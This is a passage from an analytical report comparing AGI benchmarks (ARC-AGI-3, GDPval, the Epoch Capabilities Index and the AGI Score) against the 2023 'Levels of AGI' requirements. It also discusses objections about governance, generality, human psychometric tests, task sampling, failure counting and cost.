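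ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, and at 98.5% and 95.8% on the two earlier versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its perfect score and got 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

The foundation has repeatedly discussed with OpenAI how best to test the company's models, especially how to handle compaction of long conversations, and has had to decide what help is fair. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but not software made for the benchmark. The foundation has evidence for excluding such software. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The extra points on the first game came largely from the researchers'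 strategy.

The score also does not account for cost. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The fourth requirement concerns what a system can do, not whether anyone would pay for it, so leaving out cost is consistent with that requirement. Cost matters, however, if AGI is defined by efficiency.

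ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the series deliberately leaves out language and knowledge. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

Numbered versions show which set of tasks a score belongs to, but scores are not comparable across versions, and it is hard to produce new versions as fast as AI systems improve. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, whereas scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months.

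The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more such tasks. This approach is very close to the 2023 rule for denying a level but, like DeepMind's November contest, is less useful for awarding one.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, draws its 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including film editors and compliance officers. These are the highest-earning, mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

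GDPval's tasks produce work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a research group, an expert in the field is shown a task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. GDPval therefore meets the third requirement better than the other measures do. It also relies on human judgement, which Morris and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need.

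By December 2025, Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, was discussing a win rate of 70.9% against professionals. Such figures depend on whether ties are counted. The public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so a model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses scores either 50% or 70%.

If the professionals were a random sample of people with the relevant skill, a model's win rate would equal its average percentile across the tasks. But an average is not enough to assign a level. A model at the 70th percentile on every task would win 70% of the time, and so would a model that beat every professional on 70% of the tasks and lost to every professional on the rest. The first model would be at least Competent on all the tasks, but the second would be on only 70% of them, which might not be enough. To tell the two apart, testers would need work from many professionals on each task.

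The human comparison has also become harder to follow for newer models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes its own ranking on GDPval tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third at 1856. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, which compare the models with one another but do not show what share of professionals either would beat. Under the usual Elo formula, a ten-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 51% of the time.

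GDPval leaves out much of general intelligence. OpenAI admits that the test covers very few of the tasks people do in their jobs, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The test also omits work outside the economy, although *Levels of AGI* counts social and artistic value too. A judge who sees only the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, learns little about whether the system could pick up an unfamiliar skill or would ask for help when it should.

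The ARC Prize Foundation would object to the whole approach, since a model might do well on these tasks because its developer trained it on many similar ones. That objection is serious if the aim is to measure learning. But the 2023 definition of AGI is based on what a system can do at most tasks, so how the system acquired the skill matters less.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many existing benchmarks into a single scale and has no tasks of its own. This lets Epoch AI add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169.

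The index uses a method related to item response theory, which DeepMind's 2026 design also recommends. Each AI system has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the gap between the two predicts the score. A further number for each benchmark sets how steeply scores rise with ability. In the simplest version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A system with an ability of 2 should score about 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, 50% on one of difficulty 2 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two systems can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other results link them.

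This partly solves the problem of a test that changes over time. If testers add a set of very hard tasks, every system's raw score falls, but the method accounts for the tasks' difficulty, so its estimates of the systems' abilities stay roughly the same. It works less well when the new tasks require a different kind of ability, because a single number cannot show that a system is excellent at mathematics but poor at reading a diagram.

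The scale also isn't calibrated to human performance. The formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 100 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. The number 174 therefore has meaning only in relation to other systems and benchmarks. The method can't show whether it corresponds to the 40th percentile of skilled adults or the 99th.

To assign a 2023 level, Epoch AI would have to give the same benchmarks to people with the relevant skills and place those people on the scale. The comparison group would differ between benchmarks, since hard mathematics and hard programming require different skills. Epoch AI would also have to replace the single number with a separate percentile for each task, because a level depends on how many tasks a system does well enough.

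### The four measures against the eight requirements

| 2023 requirement | AGI Score | ARC-AGI series | GDPval | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad cognitive coverage | Yes, ten domains | No | Partly, digital work only | Depends on the benchmarks included |
| 2. Metacognitive tasks | Partly; little on knowing one's limits | Learning only | Not directly | Depends on the benchmarks included |
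| 3. Ecological validity | No | No | Yes, for paid work | Depends on the benchmarks included |
| 4. Capability shown without deployment or a human-like process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Percentiles against skilled adults | No, a fixed standard | Partly, a median from small groups | Partly, one professional's work at a time | No human scale |
| 6. Human psychological tests only after vetting | Adapts such tests; their validity for AI is uncertain | Uses its own tasks | Uses its own tasks | Has no tasks of its own |
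| 7. A procedure for new tasks | No, left to each tester | For making them, not for agreeing on them | No, a fixed set | Adds benchmarks; Epoch AI decides |
| 8. Many organisations and disciplines | Yes | One foundation, with outside testers | One company, with professionals from 44 occupations | Many benchmark authors, one organisation combining them |

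## Objections to the design and obstacles to building it

Neither the four measures nor the design in "Levels of AGI" includes a procedure for rival organisations to agree on a new task. Researchers have also raised more fundamental objections, some of which apply to any test of general intelligence.

### Nobody is appointed to decide

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, graded definitions of AGI on how well they would work as public standards. The study belongs to design science, in which researchers build a tool and evaluate it against its stated purpose. Here the tool is a set of five criteria, each graded low, partial or high. These are the grades for three of the definitions:

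| Criterion | What a high grade requires | Levels of AGI | AGI Score | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | a test or threshold whose result others could reproduce | Partial | High | High |
| Generality | breadth fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions | High | High | High |
| Autonomy | a clear statement of whether AGI must act on its own | High | Partial | Partial |
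| Comparison group | a standard precise enough to test against | Partial | High | High |
| Stability | recorded changes that leave earlier results interpretable | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Aguilera Briones gave "Levels of AGI" only partial grades for its test and its stability. The paper lists what a future benchmark should be like but supplies nothing to run, and it sets no procedure for changing the levels or the tasks. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the grading, and concedes that nobody has checked whether a second person would give the same grades. But these two grades are hard to dispute, since Morris and colleagues said they had not built the test, and they gave the procedure only one sentence.

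No definition in the study earned a high grade for stability. ARC-AGI did not get one, despite its numbered versions, because scores from different versions are not comparable.

Besides grading each definition, Aguilera Briones records who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who hears appeals and who may change the rules. A leading AI laboratory wrote "Levels of AGI", and nobody has the job of certifying results or hearing appeals. An institution running the benchmark would have to fill these roles and set a rule for whether new tasks affect old ratings. The stability criterion suggests they should not. The hypothetical system that fell from Competent to Emerging when testers added five tasks would then keep its Competent rating, labelled with the ten-task version, and only later ratings would use all fifteen tasks.

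A lot of money can depend on such rules. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI was reached, and that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying payments to technological milestones. According to Aguilera Briones, the companies' public statements do not explain the change.

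Morris and colleagues proposed involving many organisations to address the problem of authority. The GEM benchmark showed that researchers from dozens of institutions can vote on a first set of tasks, but not how they would vote if a company's contract depended on the outcome.

### Generality as a matter of degree

The 2023 grid has only two values for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels above zero:

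| Level | What the system can do | Examples, as placed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks | none |

Morris and colleagues have a partial reply, since their definition of generality already allows for degrees. A benchmark could report the range of tasks directly. The invented system with ten tasks reached the 50th percentile on seven of them and the 90th on two. If each task stood for a domain, the system would be at G.4 by the Competent standard but no higher than G.3 by the Expert standard. Reporting both results gives a reader more information than a single label, and testers would not have to agree on a pass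 fraction first.

Rating a system's generality would require an agreed list of domains, because whether the system has mastered a majority can depend on whether language counts as one domain or three (reading, writing and translation, say). The scale is also coarse in the middle. Level G.3 covers everything from a few domains to almost half of them, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that level.

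### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists have spent a century developing tests of human ability, and reusing them would save much work. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used intelligence test. They converted parts of it into prompts for six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared them with human norms.

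Most of the models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st for perceptual reasoning, which involves tasks such as completing a visual pattern. The exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored at the 82nd percentile for verbal comprehension, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored at the 10th for perceptual reasoning.

The working-memory result shows why Morris and colleagues wanted to vet such tests first. In one task, a person hears a string of digits once and has to repeat it from memory, but a language model receives the digits as text that stays available while it answers. The task may therefore measure copying more than memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 99.9th percentile for working memory, while GPT-4, a closely related model, scored just 2 points out of 10 for working memory on the AGI Score.

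Because so many scores were at the top or bottom of the human scale, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder test with 428 items. Some of its number strings are up to 1,600 items long, whereas the human version stops at nine. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of one set of algebra puzzles when they were presented in words and 28% when they were presented in pictures, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% in both formats. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that such gaps may reflect a fundamental limit of the models' design. Models improved more slowly at spotting what is missing from a picture, with accuracy rising from 53% for the oldest model to 80% for the newest. The new test is scored relative to other models, so it cannot supply the human percentiles that the 2023 levels require.

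Current models have large visual weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test of visual perception, the models' counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and models with higher overall scores did not always score higher on every ability.

#### A common factor in AI scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence, and it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. If AI systems had a similar factor, performance on a modest number of tasks could predict performance on many others, so a benchmark would need to cover less.

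Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a single general factor in the published scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. Part of this reflects progress, because newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77%.

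The factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second figure is based on four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. When he instead added models one at a time to a growing pool, the factor always explained at least 90% of the variation.

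Even a strong factor would not show that a human test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Models may score alike because they learn from similar data. Krakauer's core benchmarks also cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming but not vision or social skills. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' answers with people's in experiments from 100 papers, found that the same model could match people's answers almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic. A few tasks are therefore weak evidence about a whole ability.

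#### The case against adding up abilities

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a different objection, mainly to the AGI Score. He compares general intelligence to what philosophers of biology call a homeostatic property cluster, a set of features that occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many features because they share ancestors and reproduce with one another. Reynolds thinks general intelligence likewise consists of both abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together under strain, so a test that adds up separate abilities on one occasion does not measure those mechanisms.

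He would give more weight to the abilities that matter most to other abilities, and would retest systems after delays and without their usual tools. Three measures would track whether a system's strengths and weaknesses stay the same, whether it retains what it was taught, and whether it corrects its errors. He multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so that a high score cannot fully make up for a low one. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.545, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67.

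The retests are the more convincing half of the proposal. Reynolds argues that a system unable to store new memories lacks something essential, but his example weights give long-term storage only 7%, compared with 10% in the AGI Score, so they would penalise such a system less. Google DeepMind's 2026 design avoids the problem of combining scores by reporting ten faculties separately. Testing each faculty in a single session could still fail to detect that a skill is gone the next day.

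### Testing an open-ended ability with a finite list

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which Morris and colleagues cite, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues questioned whether any benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The rooms hold an arbitrary selection of objects, and the last door, marked "everything else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that influential benchmarks resemble the museum. Researchers treat a high score as progress towards general intelligence, but each benchmark contains only the tasks that particular people chose, often for convenience, and a larger benchmark would still contain only a selection.

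The living benchmark is a growing set of tasks. It cannot show that a system can do everything, but the 2023 definition requires only most tasks, and a sample can support a claim about most tasks. Suppose testers had a complete list of tasks and drew 300 at random. A system that failed 1% of the tasks on the list would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the system's failure rate on the full list was below 1%.

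No complete list of tasks exists to sample from. People propose tasks because they find them interesting or because models fail them, so the additions are far from a random sample. They fill known gaps but don't make the benchmark representative. For that, testers would first have to define the collection of tasks they are sampling from, as GDPval roughly does for digital work by starting from 44 occupations. The result would then apply to most tasks in that collection, but testers would still have to judge which activities matter when choosing it.

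*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes abandoning the list of tasks. Systems would have to solve tasks in, for example, ten different simulated worlds about which nothing is known in advance. This would make it harder to train for the test, but someone would still have to select the worlds. The worlds might also be nothing like ours, so success in them would provide little evidence of ability at the tasks people value.

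### When a failure should count

Under the 2023 rule, a system does not reach a level if testers find an ordinary task that it cannot "adequately" perform, and testers who search long enough will probably find one. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam is a collection of such tasks. Kelly and colleagues chose its starting questions because they are simple and relatable, and because it is surprising when a leading model gets them wrong.

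The five best models look very different depending on how one counts:

| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Being right in at least one of four tries | 100% |
| Being right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Being right every time, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

By the first count, none of the groups of questions is beyond these models, so it is hard to say that they *cannot* do the tasks. But the word in the rule is "adequately", and someone who miscounts the mugs on a table every few attempts is not adequate at counting. The strictest count fits that word best, provided that people face the same requirement. Repetition magnifies small differences. If a person is right 99% of the time and a model 97%, the person will get four independent questions all right about 96% of the time and the model about 89%, which widens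 the gap from two percentage points to more than seven.

A sensible version of the rule would count a failure against a system only if it recurs across repeated attempts and variants of the task that people handle reliably. The preprint's "several" implied roughly that a single failure would not be enough.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes the opposite approach and scores a system by its worst results. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning or memory, and uses the system's lowest result in each family as its score. To reach a level, the system must pass a threshold in every family. This prevents high scores on some tests from hiding a low score on another, but it suits a living benchmark badly. Adding a test can lower a system's score in a family but never raise it, so an unchanged system could only lose levels as the benchmark grew.

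### What the work would cost

Every task in the 2023 design needs a comparison group of skilled adults, and small groups give unreliable baselines. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, the human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. Claude Fable scored 81.9%. If one of the nine had scored 17 points lower, the baseline would have fallen below the model's score.

If 100 people attempted each task, a percentile estimate near the 90th would have a standard error of about three points, which is tolerable. A benchmark of 500 tasks would then need 50,000 sittings. ARC Prize paid members of the public roughly $13 per attempt to play short games, and at that rate the sittings would cost about $650,000. Lawyers or engineers doing realistic work would cost far more, and many sittings would need repeating whenever better software changed what people could do.

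Writing the tasks also costs money. Humanity's Last Exam, an unrelated test of very difficult academic questions, had a prize fund of $500,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

Even so, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from that exam had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered those correctly would have lost marks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and also found faulty evaluations. After the regrading, the models scored close to the maximum. This work involved at least twelve physics advisers and more than twenty people checking data for a single subject.

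Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. The Stanford AIMS Lab keeps a public database of how models answered each item in several benchmarks. For Humanity's Last Exam, it can show the official answers and the models' responses but not the questions, because access to those is restricted. The physics reviewers found the 16 errors because they could read the questions. If a living benchmark kept its tasks fully private, only a few appointed auditors could check them for errors.

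### Why no full benchmark has appeared

In 2023, Morris and colleagues cited the documented reasons for not building the benchmark, which are that the work is complex and needs many perspectives. The costs and errors in smaller tests show that the work is complex, but not that cost has stopped anyone from trying.

Rapid progress in AI is plausibly another obstacle. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues already doubt that their new test can detect improvements in future models, and ARC-AGI-3 was nearly solved within about six months. An organisation that spent two years recruiting comparison groups might find that many of its tasks had become too easy by the time it finished.

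A more speculative explanation is that AI companies might, for commercial reasons, prefer to avoid having outsiders judge whether they have reached AGI, or prefer to write the test themselves. Aguilera Briones records such commercial interests but warns against inferring a motive from them.
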